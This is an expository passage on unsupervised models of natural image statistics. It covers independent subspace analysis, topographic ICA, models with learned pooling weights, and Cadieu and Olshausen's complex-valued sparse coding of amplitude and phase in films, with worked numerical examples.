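Hebbian learning changes a connection in proportion to the product of its input and the neuron's output, here sᵢz. Hyvärinen and Hoyer interpret their rule as a Hebbian term modulated by the output of the block. In the energy model, the block's output is the response of the complex cell that pools the simple cells' outputs, so this response scales each simple cell's Hebbian change. With only one filter per block, sᵢ/‖S‖ reduces to the sign of sᵢ, and the simple cells learn without a shared signal.

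The minus sign appears to make the rule anti-Hebbian, since it weakens the response to every patch. But the orthonormality constraint changes its effect. On whitened data, the plain Hebbian terms of all the patches average to wᵢ itself. Adding any multiple of them changes only the filter's length, which the constraint then restores. The rule is therefore equivalent, on average, to

Δwᵢ ∝ (c − 1/‖S‖)·sᵢ·z

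for any constant c. If c is 0.5, the filter moves towards patterns that drive its block above a norm of 2 and away from patterns that drive it less. Strong block responses become stronger and weak ones weaker, which makes the norm sparse. Whether a given patch strengthens or weakens a filter's response depends on the whole block, so a filter with a small output can still learn from a patch to which its partners respond strongly.

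### Forty blocks from natural images

For the main experiment, Hyvärinen and Hoyer took 50,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from random places in greyscale photographs of animals, meadows, forests and other outdoor scenes. They removed the mean brightness of each patch, reduced the 256 dimensions to 160 with principal component analysis and whitened the result. Reducing the dimensions speeds up the computation and also removes the finest detail. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a test of phase invariance needs to leave this detail out because phase is not properly defined at the highest frequency that a grid of pixels can represent.

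The 160 filters formed 40 blocks of four. Within a block, the filters had approximately the same orientation and frequency and lay close together, but their phases differed considerably. As the phase of the stimulus varied, a block's smallest response was usually at least two-thirds of its largest, whereas the output of a single linear filter passes through zero. Blocks were about as selective for orientation as single filters were. When the researchers used two-dimensional blocks instead, the filters learned from photographs formed pairs about a quarter-cycle apart in phase, like the pairs Adelson and Bergen had designed into the energy model.

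A smallest response that is two-thirds of the largest is some way from perfect invariance. If the block norm is the response, two filters that respond equally strongly to a grating give this ratio when their phases are 67° apart instead of 90°. Larger blocks also help with small movements. *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, a shorter conference paper by Hyvärinen and Hoyer, reports that four-dimensional blocks were much more tolerant of shifts than two-dimensional ones.

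Phase invariance alone would be weak evidence that the learned blocks resemble complex cells. The squared response of any linear filter to a moving grating rises and falls as a sinusoid, and adding several with different timing tends to give a fairly constant sum. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that even filters with random weights produce similar curves. But random filters lack selectivity for orientation and frequency, and the learned blocks resemble complex cells because they combine this selectivity with phase invariance.

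The model could also have learned a different invariance. The horizontal and vertical derivatives of a round Gaussian blob are simple edge detectors, and their linear combinations include the same detector at every orientation. They therefore span a subspace whose norm does not depend on orientation, and this subspace fits the form of ISA as well as a quarter-cycle pair does. Since the density does not favour phase invariance, the learned blocks' invariance to phase and selectivity for orientation are a finding about natural images, given blocks of this kind.

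A later replication by Hyvärinen and colleagues used 50,000 larger patches (32 by 32 pixels), contrast normalisation and 64 blocks of four filters. The preferred orientations of filters in the same block were strongly correlated, but their phases showed no visible relation. Some of the ten sparsest blocks were almost completely insensitive to phase, while others remained somewhat selective for it.

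### Learning without image sequences

Two earlier models had learned similar invariances with more help from their training data, because the researcher chose which images were versions of the same thing and presented them together. In *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, Földiák (1991) trained a network on sequences in which a pattern was transformed over time, and the network learned to ignore shifts in retinal position. Kohonen's network likewise developed translation-invariant filters from moving or randomly displaced patterns, and it formed other kinds of filters when the pictures rotated or zoomed during training.

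ISA received patches from random, independently selected locations, so no patch was paired with a shifted copy of itself. It could group filters only by their tendency to respond strongly to the same still patches. Hyvärinen and Hoyer conclude that static images contain enough information to explain the properties of complex cells. Motion is therefore not necessary for learning these properties, at least in a model, though the visual cortex receives moving images and could well use them.

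In ISA, Hyvärinen and Hoyer also used prior knowledge differently, building the pooling into the model, whereas Földiák and Kohonen had supplied the transformation through the data. The result is an explicit probability model of images, whose likelihood can be compared with that of ICA on the same patches.

### Limits of the model

Independent subspace analysis requires a complete basis, with exactly one filter per dimension. A dictionary with more vectors than dimensions has no inverse, so linear filters would not give its coefficients exactly, and the determinant formula for the likelihood would not apply. This requirement limits the number of features. The main experiment used 160 dimensions, so it could learn only 40 four-dimensional features to cover every position, orientation and frequency in the patch.

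All blocks have the same size, which the researcher sets by hand. Cardoso's electrocardiogram would not fit this constraint, because it has one block of two coefficients and one of a single coefficient. Hyvärinen and colleagues compared block sizes by likelihood on patches of 24 by 24 pixels. They found that blocks of 32 dimensions fitted best, but they advise against taking this number too seriously because it depends heavily on the contrast normalisation. The four dimensions in the original experiment are thus a convenient setting, not an estimate of how many dimensions an edge needs.

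The uniform density over directions is another simplification, because it makes the phases in different blocks independent, while a sharp edge requires particular phases at several frequencies at once. When Hyvärinen and colleagues generated artificial patches by combining block norms from real images with random directions, the results looked much like those from ICA, with no visible improvement from the added invariance.

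The model fixes the pooling in advance. Each block's output is the square root of an equally weighted sum of squared filter outputs, and only the filters are learned. In the likelihood comparison, larger blocks fitted better than blocks of size one, which are ordinary ICA. This partly answers the objection that such a model will produce pooled units from any data. The partition is also rigid, because two filters must either share a block or be independent. Energy correlations between blocks remained after fitting, although the model assumes they are zero. Hyvärinen and Hoyer next let the blocks overlap.

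## Topographic ICA and learned pooling

In topographic ICA, each coefficient has its own block, which contains it and its neighbours on a line, ring or grid. These blocks overlap, so no boundary separates one group of coefficients from the next. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki proposed the model in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (2001) to use the dependence that remains between coefficients after ICA. They made the ordering part of the estimation, so that the algorithm looks for filters that can be ordered. Running ICA first and measuring the energy correlations afterwards would order only an arbitrary subset of the possible filters, because on images the filters that ICA finds depend on the starting point.

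Most earlier topographic maps place similar vectors close together. That does not work for orthonormal filters, which are all equally far apart. Hyvärinen and Hoyer explain that energy correlation can still order them, because two orthogonal filters may often respond strongly to the same patches.

### Neighbours that share variance

The model extends the shared variance variable that explains energy correlation. Each coefficient is the product of a scale dᵢ and a random number tᵢ:

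sᵢ = dᵢ·tᵢ, where dᵢ = φ(h(i,1)u₁ + h(i,2)u₂ + … + h(i,n)uₙ)

The tᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The uₖ are independent non-negative random numbers, one for each place on the grid. The neighbourhood function h(i,k) gives non-negative weights, which the researcher fixes in advance, typically 1 if places i and k are close and 0 otherwise. The function φ is monotonic and turns the weighted sum of the uₖ into a scale.

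The coefficients are uncorrelated, and two of them are independent if their neighbourhoods do not overlap. If the neighbourhoods do overlap, the covariance of sᵢ² and sⱼ² equals that of dᵢ² and dⱼ². Hyvärinen and colleagues conjectured that this covariance is positive. A standard result in probability theory shows that it is at least not negative, because the uₖ are independent and the scales dᵢ and dⱼ both rise, or both fall, as any uₖ increases.

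For example, if six coefficients lie on a ring with neighbourhoods of three, and φ is the square root, then each variance dᵢ² is a sum of three of the uₖ. Adjacent coefficients share two of the three, so their variances have a correlation of 2/3. The correlation is 1/3 for coefficients two places apart and zero for opposite ones.

Other choices of h give the earlier models. If h(i,k) is 1 only when i = k, every coefficient has its own variance and the model is ordinary ICA. If h is block-diagonal, with h(i,k) equal to 1 when i and k belong to the same block and 0 otherwise, all coefficients in a block have the same scale. With Gaussian tᵢ, the density of each block is spherically symmetric, as in ISA.

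### The approximate likelihood

Nobody observes the uₖ, so the likelihood requires an integral over all their possible values, and this integral has no closed form. To simplify it, Hyvärinen and colleagues made the tᵢ Gaussian and chose φ(y) = 1/√y, so that a large uₖ means a small variance. Up to a constant, the density of the coefficients for given uₖ becomes

Πᵢ √(Σₖ h(i,k)uₖ) · exp(−½ Σₖ uₖEₖ), where Eₖ = Σᵢ h(i,k)sᵢ²

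Eₖ is the local energy of neighbourhood k, and its square root is the norm of an overlapping block. The exponential splits into one factor for each uₖ, but the square roots mix them. The approximation keeps only the coefficient's own term in each root:

√(Σₖ h(i,k)uₖ) ≈ √(h(i,i)uᵢ)

The discarded terms are never negative, so the result is a lower bound on the likelihood. The integral now separates into one-dimensional integrals, and for T whitened patches the objective is

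log L ≈ Σₜ Σₖ G(Eₖ(t)) + T·log|det W|

The function G depends on the distribution of the uₖ. If the uₖ are squares of standard Gaussian variables, G(E) is −log(1 + E) plus a constant. For their main image results, Hyvärinen and colleagues used the ISA choice, −α√E + β. With orthonormal filters, fitting the model then means minimising the sum of all the neighbourhood norms. A block-diagonal h gives the ISA objective, except that a block of m coefficients contributes its norm m times. If all blocks have the same size, this only multiplies the penalty by a constant.

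The bound can be loose. With nine equal uₖ in a neighbourhood, the square root of the sum is three times the term that remains. Osindero (2004), in *Contrastive Topographic Models*, gives a better interpretation of the objective as the exact likelihood, up to a constant, of a different model whose density is proportional to exp(Σₖ G(Eₖ)). The constant depends on h but not on the filters, so one can ignore it as long as the grid is fixed.

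Hyvärinen and colleagues tested the approximation on data generated from the original model, with 20 coefficients on a ring. The algorithm recovered the coefficients and their order from several random starting points. When the assumed neighbourhoods were smaller than the true ones, it recovered the correct order only in patches. Assuming neighbourhoods somewhat larger than the true ones unexpectedly improved convergence.

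### Six coefficients on a ring

The ring of six also shows why the penalty is lower when active coefficients are adjacent. Let each neighbourhood consist of a coefficient and the one on either side, and suppose that only two coefficients are active, with values 3 and 4. If they are at positions 1 and 2, the norms of neighbourhoods 1 to 6 are 5, 5, 4, 0, 0 and 3, which total 17. If they are at the opposite positions 1 and 4, the norms are 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 3, which total 21. Each neighbourhood that contains both active coefficients contributes 5 instead of 3 + 4, which reduces the total by 2.

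| Positions of the values 3 and 4 | Neighbourhoods containing both | Ring penalty | Penalty with blocks {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 17 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 17 | 21 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 19 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 21 | 21 |

The last column shows the ISA penalty, with each block norm counted three times to put it on the same scale as the ring penalty. In ISA, positions 3 and 4 are unrelated because they fall in different blocks. The ring penalty has no block boundaries and rises by the same amount with each additional step between two positions.

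The overlap also removes the freedom to rotate coefficients without changing the penalty. In ISA, rotating the pair (3, 4) into (5, 0) within a block leaves the penalty unchanged. On the ring, the same rotation at positions 1 and 2 lowers the penalty from 17 to 15, because neighbourhoods 3 and 6 each contain only one of the two coefficients. Topographic ICA therefore has preferred axes, and its individual filters are more meaningful than those in an ISA block, which are an arbitrary choice among the sets that span the same subspace.

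The sum of neighbourhood norms can also serve as a penalty in sparse coding with a reconstruction error. Koray Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used it this way in 2009 to learn maps of image filters, and the structured penalties of Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues allow overlapping groups on a grid as well as separate blocks. Coefficients can then be exactly zero, but the overlap restricts which ones can be zero together. A norm has a sharp corner only where all its coefficients are zero, so the penalty generally switches off whole neighbourhoods rather than single coefficients. On the ring, the zeros must form runs of at least three, so either all six coefficients are active or the active ones form a single run of at most three. Two opposite coefficients cannot be the only active ones, even if the image contains exactly those two features.

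### Maps learned from photographs

For their image experiments, Hyvärinen and colleagues prepared 16-by-16 patches as for ISA. They placed the 160 filters on a two-dimensional grid and joined its opposite edges to form a torus, so that no filter was at a border. Each neighbourhood was a square of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 filters.

The filters were localised, oriented patterns much like those of ordinary ICA, but their orientation, position and frequency now tended to change gradually from one filter to the next. Phase differed widely even between adjacent filters. With 3-by-3 neighbourhoods, frequency strongly influenced the arrangement. With 5-by-5 neighbourhoods, orientation and position dominated, frequency had little influence, and the filters were more elongated. A smaller neighbourhood, containing only a filter and its four nearest neighbours, ordered the filters only weakly and gave results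 closer to ordinary ICA.

The orthonormality constraint, which keeps filters from converging on the same pattern, helps explain why phase behaves differently. Two filters that differ only in phase can be orthogonal if their phases are a quarter of a cycle apart, and they still respond strongly to the same patches. The plane spanned by such a pair has room for only two orthogonal filters, so the others in a neighbourhood must also differ slightly in position, orientation or frequency.

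Such a neighbourhood works like a complex cell, since its local energy is the sum of the squared outputs of filters that differ mainly in phase. Tests of this on 16-by-16 patches gave unsatisfactory results, probably because 160 filters were too few for position to vary smoothly. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore trained a larger model on 32-by-32 patches, with 625 filters on a 25-by-25 torus and 5-by-5 neighbourhoods. As the phase of the stimulus varied, the smallest local energy was usually at least half of the largest, which corresponds to a ratio of at least 0.71 between the norms (the square roots of the energies). The neighbourhoods also tolerated larger shifts than single filters did and were about as selective for orientation.

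In the 3-by-3 experiment, energy correlations fell with distance on the grid, as the model predicts, but levelled off above zero instead of reaching it. Hyvärinen and colleagues expect that they would reach zero in much larger patches. Differences in contrast between patches probably also contribute to the remaining correlation, because the patches had no contrast normalisation.

### An order the data may lack

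The algorithm fills every place on the grid, whether or not the data have a two-dimensional order. Hyvärinen and colleagues chose two dimensions only because the result is easy to plot, and left open how many dimensions natural images need. Even without phase, an oriented filter has two position coordinates, an orientation and a frequency. A two-dimensional map cannot keep all filters that are close in these four properties next to each other. When the neighbourhoods grew, the main influence on the map changed from frequency to orientation and position, which suggests that the researcher's settings partly determine which relationships the map shows.

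An experiment with magnetic recordings of brain activity shows that signals can become neighbours by accident. Hyvärinen and colleagues asked a subject to blink, move the eyes and bite, then arranged 20 signals from the recordings on a ring. The biting signals ended up side by side in practically every run, and the eye signals quite often did. In one run the heartbeat was next to the signal of a digital watch, but this did not recur consistently from other starting points. Repeating the fit is a simple test of whether two neighbours belong together, though it cannot show that two dimensions are enough.

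Imposing a topographic order on the components seems to make them only slightly less independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues estimated that their measure of redundancy differed by about 2% between topographic and ordinary ICA on images, compared with 50% between ICA and principal components.

A wrong order does more harm if the model makes stronger assumptions about neighbours. In correlated topographic analysis, Sasaki and colleagues assume that neighbouring coefficients tend to have the same sign as well as similar energy. On a ring, the penalty is

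Σᵢ |sᵢ| + Σᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁|

Adjacent values of 3 and 4 give a penalty of 15, while 3 and −4 give 21. Topographic ICA gives 17 in both cases. On natural images, the method produced a similar map of position and orientation, but most phases now clustered near ±90°, so the filters looked like edges rather than bars. In simulations with independent sources, it separated them less accurately than ICA or topographic ICA, presumably because it forced correlations onto neighbours that had none.

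*Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2015) removed the fixed order by learning a separate weight for every pair |sᵢ − sⱼ|. In simulations with ten independent sources, the new method was about as accurate as ICA. When three of the ten were dependent, it recovered that group, while ICA and the fixed ring did not.

### Learning what to pool

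Several groups had already replaced the fixed table h with one learned from images, though they kept to dependence between magnitudes. Karklin and Lewicki (2005), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Learning Nonlinear Statistical Regularities*, start from the observation that the variances of ICA coefficients change from place to place in a photograph. On the surface of a log, for example, filters aligned with the grain vary more than the others. In their model, each coefficient has a sparse distribution with scale λᵢ, and

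log λᵢ = Cᵢ₁v₁ + Cᵢ₂v₂ + … + constant

Each column of C is a density component, a pattern of variances learned from the data, and the sparse variables vₖ set how strongly each pattern applies to a patch. If every vₖ is zero, the model is ordinary ICA. Unlike the uₖ of topographic ICA, the vₖ can be negative. With Cᵢₖ = 0.7, a vₖ of 1 doubles the scale of coefficient i, and a vₖ of −1 halves it. A single component can therefore make some coefficients more variable while making others less variable.

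They learned the components on top of a fixed set of ICA filters, and found the best vₖ for each patch by gradient ascent. On artificial data the method recovered the true components, and on pure noise it found only small random values. The components learned from photographs were not a set of complex cells. An earlier paper on the same approach, *A Model for Learning Variance Components of Natural Images* (Karklin and Lewicki, 2002), describes the learned code as representing abstract properties such as the location, scale and texture of objects. About half of the components in the 2005 paper involved a large fraction of all the filters, according to *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching* (Köster and Hyvärinen, 2009).

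Restricting the weights to non-negative values leads to a model much closer to topographic ICA. Welling, Osindero and Hinton (2002), in *Learning Sparse Topographic Representations with Products of Student-t Distributions*, introduced a version with fixed neighbourhoods, and Osindero, Welling and Hinton (2005), in *Topographic Product Models Applied To Natural Scene Statistics*, set out the general form. The density of a patch x is proportional to exp(−E(x)), with

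E(x) = Σₖ αₖ log(1 + ½ Σᵢ h(k,i)(wᵢ·x)²), h(k,i) ≥ 0

Apart from scaling, this is the topographic ICA objective with the logarithmic G, but h can be learned. The model can also have more filters than dimensions, because it computes filter outputs directly from the patch without inverting the dictionary.

Learning h makes the normalising constant important, because without it an algorithm could raise the unnormalised likelihood of any data by setting every weight to zero. Since the constant is intractable, Osindero and colleagues used contrastive divergence, which compares the gradient of E on real patches with its gradient on patches altered by a brief round of random sampling. Learning lowers the energy of the real patches relative to the altered ones, and the constant cancels in the comparison.

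Osindero found it difficult to learn filters and pooling weights together from the start. He therefore gave each pool one filter, trained the filters, and then allowed the weights to change. The filters stayed essentially the same, while each pool came to include other filters of similar position, orientation and frequency. Compared with single filters, the pooled outputs were considerably less sensitive to phase, somewhat less sensitive to position, and about as selective for orientation and frequency.

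When Osindero and colleagues instead fixed the pools as 3-by-3 neighbourhoods on a torus, with 1.7 times as many filters as dimensions, the same three properties varied smoothly but phase did not. Position was well ordered locally but not across the whole map. They explain the ordering by the central limit theorem. Summing the energies of roughly independent filters gives a more Gaussian distribution, whereas the model assumes a sparse one, so it fits better when dependent filters share a pool.

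Köster and Hyvärinen's model replaces the logarithm with a square root:

log p(x) = −Σₖ √(1 + Σᵢ h(k,i)(wᵢ·x)²) − log Z

They estimated it by score matching, which fits the gradient of the log-density with respect to the patch. The constant log Z disappears on differentiation. The gradient of the true density is unknown, but integration by parts removes it from the objective and leaves the average over patches of

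Σⱼ (½ψⱼ² + ∂ψⱼ/∂xⱼ), where ψⱼ = ∂log p/∂xⱼ

For a one-dimensional density proportional to exp(−λx²/2), this average is ½λ²E[x²] − λ. It is smallest at λ = 1/E[x²], which is the correct value for a Gaussian with mean zero, and the calculation doesn't use the normalising constant.

The image data were 20,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, contrast-normalised and whitened to 120 dimensions. The model had 120 filters and 120 pools, and the weights of each pool summed to one. More than 10,000 of the 14,400 pooling weights ended up at or near zero. A typical pool combined a few filters with similar orientation and frequency but different phases, which is the grouping that ISA and topographic ICA assume in advance. Speech recordings gave even smaller pools, some with only three filters, which had similar frequencies and slightly different timing.

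Unlike Osindero, Köster and Hyvärinen think the filters need to adapt to the pooling. When they learned the pooling weights with the filters frozen, the responses of even the most phase-invariant tenth of the pools varied by 40% with phase. That variation almost vanished when they went on to train the filters and weights together.

These results are good evidence for grouping filters that differ in phase, since two estimation methods produced this grouping without fixed blocks. They are not evidence for a two-dimensional grid, because neither model with learned weights gave its pools positions. On images, Köster and Hyvärinen started the non-negative model only with one filter per pool, which may have favoured small pools. They did this because random starting weights, which reached the correct solution on artificial data, took about ten times as many iterations.

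The learned pooling also depended on how the weights were constrained. When Köster and Hyvärinen fixed the sum of squared weights in each pool instead of the plain sum, some pools became larger and less selective for position. When they also allowed negative weights and changed the nonlinear functions, the complex-cell behaviour disappeared. In one version, some units subtracted the energy of one filter from that of another. Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), this is equivalent to multiplying the outputs of two different oriented filters, so these units respond to the combination of the two filters' outputs rather than to a single edge at any phase.

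## Complex-valued sparse coding: amplitude and phase

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) treats every direction within a block as equally likely, so it measures how strongly a feature is present but does not use its phase. In a film, however, a feature's phase changes whenever the edge it describes moves, and the phases of all the features on a moving object change together. *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies* (Cadieu and Olshausen, 2008) represents phase with a separate variable and adds a second layer that learns how phases change together.

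### Two coefficients as one complex number

A complex number z = a·exp(iφ) is a point in the plane at distance a from zero (its amplitude) and at angle φ (its phase). In the new model, both the coefficients and the dictionary vectors are complex. Each dictionary vector bₖ = rₖ + i·qₖ consists of two ordinary images, rₖ and qₖ, and the film frame at time t is

x(t) = Re(z̄₁(t)b₁) + Re(z̄₂(t)b₂) + … + noise

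Here Re takes the real part and z̄ = a·exp(−iφ) is the complex conjugate of z. Multiplying out gives

x(t) = Σₖ aₖ(t)·(cos φₖ(t)·rₖ + sin φₖ(t)·qₖ) + noise

The images rₖ and qₖ are the same for every frame, so the amplitudes and phases have to account for all movement in the film.

The second formula shows that a complex coefficient is a two-dimensional block in polar coordinates. The block's ordinary coefficients are a·cos φ and a·sin φ, its norm is a, and its within-block coordinate is φ. In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009) point out that M complex dictionary vectors are equivalent to 2M real ones, with each pair sharing an amplitude and a phase. A real dictionary with blocks of two can therefore produce every image that a complex dictionary can.

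Its advantage is that it gives transformations a simple form. Multiplying z by exp(iθ), a complex number of length one, adds θ to the phase and leaves the amplitude alone. The image then contains a different pattern from the same subspace. In real coordinates the same step is a rotation of the pair, with the matrix

[cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. One angle describes the transformation for any starting phase and any amplitude, and the angles of successive transformations simply add up.

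### A shift of two pixels

For a striped pattern, the transformation is a shift. Let r be a cosine grating with 0.1 cycles per pixel and q the matching sine grating. A coefficient with amplitude a and phase φ then produces the brightness a·cos(36°·u − φ) at horizontal position u. Moving the pattern 2 pixels to the right replaces u by u − 2, which has the same effect as adding 72° to φ. For a grating of amplitude 2 that moves 2 pixels per frame, the coefficients are:

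| Frame | Phase | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 2.00 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.62 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 2 | 144° | −1.62 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 3 | 216° | −1.62 | −1.18 | 2 |
| 4 | 288° | 0.62 | −1.90 | 2 |
| 5 | 0° | 2.00 | 0 | 2 |

The amplitude is exactly constant only because the grating fills the patch. If the dictionary vectors and the pattern both fade out under a bell-shaped envelope with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, a shift of 2 pixels still advances the phase by 72°, but the amplitude falls by 4%. After 10 pixels the phase is back where it started and the amplitude is down to 37% of its original value, so phase gives the pattern's position only within a small region, and other dictionary vectors are needed to represent the pattern beyond it.

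The size of the phase advance depends on the pattern. By the Fourier shift theorem, which Fiquet and Simoncelli (2023), in *A polar prediction model for learning to represent visual transformations*, take as their starting point, it is proportional to frequency. A grating with 0.05 cycles per pixel would advance by only 36°. In two dimensions, only movement across the stripes counts, so

Δφₖ = 360°·(fₖ·v)

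where v is the shift in pixels and fₖ is the frequency of pattern k, in cycles per pixel, along the horizontal and vertical axes.

### Sparse, slow amplitudes and free phases

Cadieu and Olshausen based the model on two earlier observations. In 1999, Christoph Zetzsche and colleagues found that pairs of coefficients from neighbouring dictionary vectors have a sparse but circularly symmetric joint distribution. In 2003, Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen described a coefficient's variation during a film as the product of a smooth envelope and a quickly changing variable.

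Olshausen and colleagues explain the circular symmetry by interpolation. An image feature usually lies between two dictionary vectors. As the feature moves, activity passes gradually from one vector's coefficient to the other's, so the pair of coefficients traces an arc.

The prior on each amplitude has a sparse term and a slow term:

P(aₖ(t) | aₖ(t−1)) ∝ exp(−λaₖ(t) − (aₖ(t) − aₖ(t−1))²)

The first layer has no prior on phase, so every phase is equally probable and can change by any amount between frames. With x̂(t) for the reconstruction of frame t and σ² for the noise variance, the quantity to minimise is

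E₁ = Σₜ ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖²/σ² + Σₜ Σₖ [λaₖ(t) + (aₖ(t) − aₖ(t−1))²]

The term λaₖ is the ISA penalty on block norms. The slow term is new, and it favours pairs whose subspace contains successive versions of a moving pattern. For the grating in the table, it is zero at every step because the amplitude never changes. If the same term were applied to the two real coefficients separately, each step would add a penalty of 5.53.

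Linear filters cannot give the coefficients here, because the main experiment used 400 complex dictionary vectors, equivalent to 800 real ones, for patches of 400 pixels. Many combinations of coefficients reproduce the same frame, and the algorithm searches for the one with the lowest E₁ by gradient descent on the amplitudes and phases. At each step, it computes the inner products of the residual, the part of the frame not yet reconstructed, with rₖ and qₖ. These give a point in the plane of the pair. The component of this point along the direction of the current phase changes the amplitude, and the component at right angles, multiplied by the amplitude, changes the phase.

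For example, suppose that rₖ and qₖ have length one and are at right angles, that the current estimate has amplitude 2 and phase 0°, and that the grating has moved to 72°. The residual has coordinates −1.38 and 1.90, so the step lowers the amplitude and advances the phase. As the phase approaches 72°, later steps raise the amplitude again, to slightly below 2 because of the sparse penalty. The slow term limits the temporary dip.

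Once the coefficients have settled, the algorithm updates the dictionary as in ordinary sparse coding and rescales its vectors to length one.

### The first layer after training

The model was trained on 20 by 20 pixel patches of nature documentaries from Hans van Hateren's collection. The films show animals moving in grassland along rivers and streams, and they include camera movements and borders where one moving surface covers another. Cadieu and Olshausen whitened the frames in space but not in time, because they wanted the model to learn the temporal structure.

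The dictionary vectors became localised, oriented patterns, and the two images in each pair were roughly a quarter-cycle apart. Together the pairs covered position and frequency evenly. The model fixes which images form a pair but imposes no relation between them, so the quarter-cycle offset came from the films and the prior on the amplitudes. Changing the phase of one coefficient while keeping its amplitude constant moved an edge across its part of the patch.

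Olshausen and colleagues found that the real coefficients tended to rise and fall from frame to frame, while the amplitudes persisted and had much less power at high temporal frequencies. Some of this smoothness is expected, because the objective directly penalises changes in amplitude. During motion, the phases of active coefficients changed roughly linearly with time, although the first layer doesn't require this.

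The same paper compares these pairs with real dictionaries trained on still photographs. A real dictionary with ten times as many vectors as data dimensions, and only about 1% of its coefficients active, contained long ridges, round blobs and gratings. Complex dictionaries up to four times overcomplete contained only Gabor-like pairs. Olshausen and colleagues suggest that the more varied features may be poorly suited to representing films smoothly. But the two kinds of dictionary also differed in training data and overcompleteness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pairing.

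### Why a linear layer can use amplitudes and phases

A linear model can learn only from dependencies that appear as ordinary correlations. The coefficients of two features on the same contour typically have only an energy correlation. Replacing the coefficients with their amplitudes, which are never negative, turns this energy correlation into an ordinary one.

Motion likewise has a simpler effect on the phase than on the coefficients. When the grating of amplitude 2 moves 2 pixels, its phase advances by 72° regardless of where it starts, but its first coefficient changes by −1.38 if the phase starts at 0°, −1.90 if it starts at 90°, and +1.38 if it starts at 180°. The average change over all starting phases is zero, so a linear model predicting the change in the coefficient from the motion would always predict no change.

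The advance is also proportional to the shift v. If a whole patch moves rigidly, the phase changes of all its active features are therefore weighted sums of only two patterns, one for horizontal and one for vertical movement, with the components of v as the weights. Cadieu and Olshausen's second layer has exactly this linear form:

φₖ(t) − φₖ(t−1) = Dₖ₁w₁(t) + Dₖ₂w₂(t) + … + noise

Each column of D is a phase-shift component, a learned pattern of phase changes across the first layer. The coefficients w are sparse, and a negative coefficient reverses the motion. The noise follows a von Mises distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve for angles, with density proportional to exp(κ cos ν) for an error ν. An error of 359° therefore has the same density as an error of −1°.

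Cadieu and Olshausen trained the first layer alone, then fitted 100 phase-shift components to the phases it inferred, and finally trained both layers together. Repeated runs gave qualitatively similar results. Many components had an interpretable form:

- Some advanced the phases of high-frequency features proportionally faster than those of low-frequency ones, as the shift formula requires for rigid translation.
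- Others affected only part of the patch. One, for example, moved edges vertically in the lower part and left those above in place.
- One moved the left and right halves of the patch in opposite directions, which stretched or compressed the image.
- Another warped the upper part in a way that resembled a local rotation.

Applying one component to four different patches produced the same kind of motion in each, whatever edges the patch contained. Cadieu and Olshausen call this a transformational invariant, and give the example of a soccer ball and a football moving through the air in the same way despite their different shapes. The evidence for the invariance is mainly visual. They illustrated it with four of the 100 components, could not interpret some of the others, and were still looking for a way to quantify the different classes of components.

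The second layer also influences the first. A feature with vertical stripes responds only to horizontal movement, so its phase alone cannot determine the direction in which an object moves (the aperture problem). The second layer combines features with different orientations, and the search for each phase uses its prediction. In one test on a 50-frame sequence, phases that had changed erratically with the first layer alone changed much more regularly in the full model. The added penalty favors regular changes, so the test does not show that the new phases were more accurate.

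### Separate populations for form and motion

The 2008 model learned patterns only from the phases. Cadieu and Olshausen had suggested modelling the amplitudes too, citing Karklin and Lewicki's variance patterns as a precedent. Cadieu and Olshausen's 2012 paper, *Learning Intermediate-Level Representations of Form and Motion from Natural Movies*, modelled the amplitudes with a second population of units in the upper layer. In a talk of the same title, Cadieu (2012) reported that the units with amplitude inputs had learned extended contours, edges at several scales, textures and boundaries between textures. The units with phase-change inputs had learned translations of various sizes and directions, and more complex deformations.

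The researchers built the split between the amplitude and phase populations into the model. In Cadieu's published code, the phase-shift components and the amplitude components are separate matrices, which the program learns one after the other from the same first layer. Training determined what each population represented, but could not have produced units that mixed amplitudes with phases. A contour that extends across several features needs a patch large enough to hold them. The code includes scripts for patches of 8 by 8 and 20 by 20 pixels, and according to its documentation, the smaller size leaves little visible structure in the second layer.

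Many earlier models extracted form and motion by separate mechanisms. Cadieu and Olshausen object that such models do not record which motion belongs to which form, so one cannot reconstruct the film from their output. In the complex model, each feature's amplitude and phase refer to the same pair of images, so one can reconstruct the frame from the amplitudes and phases together.

### Undefined and ambiguous phases

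When a coefficient's amplitude is zero, every phase gives the same image, so its phase is undefined. Cadieu and Olshausen leave such coefficients out of the second layer's objective function. Because the code is sparse, the second layer can use phases from only part of the dictionary at any moment.

Phase is also more sensitive to error when the amplitude is small. An error of 0.1 at right angles to the coefficient changes the phase by about 3° if the amplitude is 2, and by about 27° if it is 0.2. The second layer's objective nonetheless weights every active coefficient equally, however weak it is. During joint inference, the image influences a phase only in proportion to the amplitude, so the phase of a weak feature mostly follows the second layer's prediction.

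Phase also wraps around. The angles 179° and −179° are almost identical, but their arithmetic mean is 0°, on the opposite side of the circle. Fiquet and Simoncelli note that cutting the circle at some angle creates a discontinuity for optimisation, while methods that "unwrap" the phase into a continuous curve are generally unstable and sensitive to noise. They avoid computing angles by using the product

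δ(t) = z(t)·z̄(t−1) / (|z(t)|·|z(t−1)|)

which equals exp(iΔφ). If the phase goes from 350° to 62°, subtraction gives −288°, but δ is exp(i·72°), the correct rotation. Their model predicts the next coefficient as δ(t)·z(t), which assumes that the phase will keep advancing at the same rate, and learns its filters by minimising the error in the next frame. On natural videos it predicted better than motion compensation, the standard technique in video compression, and was competitive with deep networks. The division still fails at zero amplitude.

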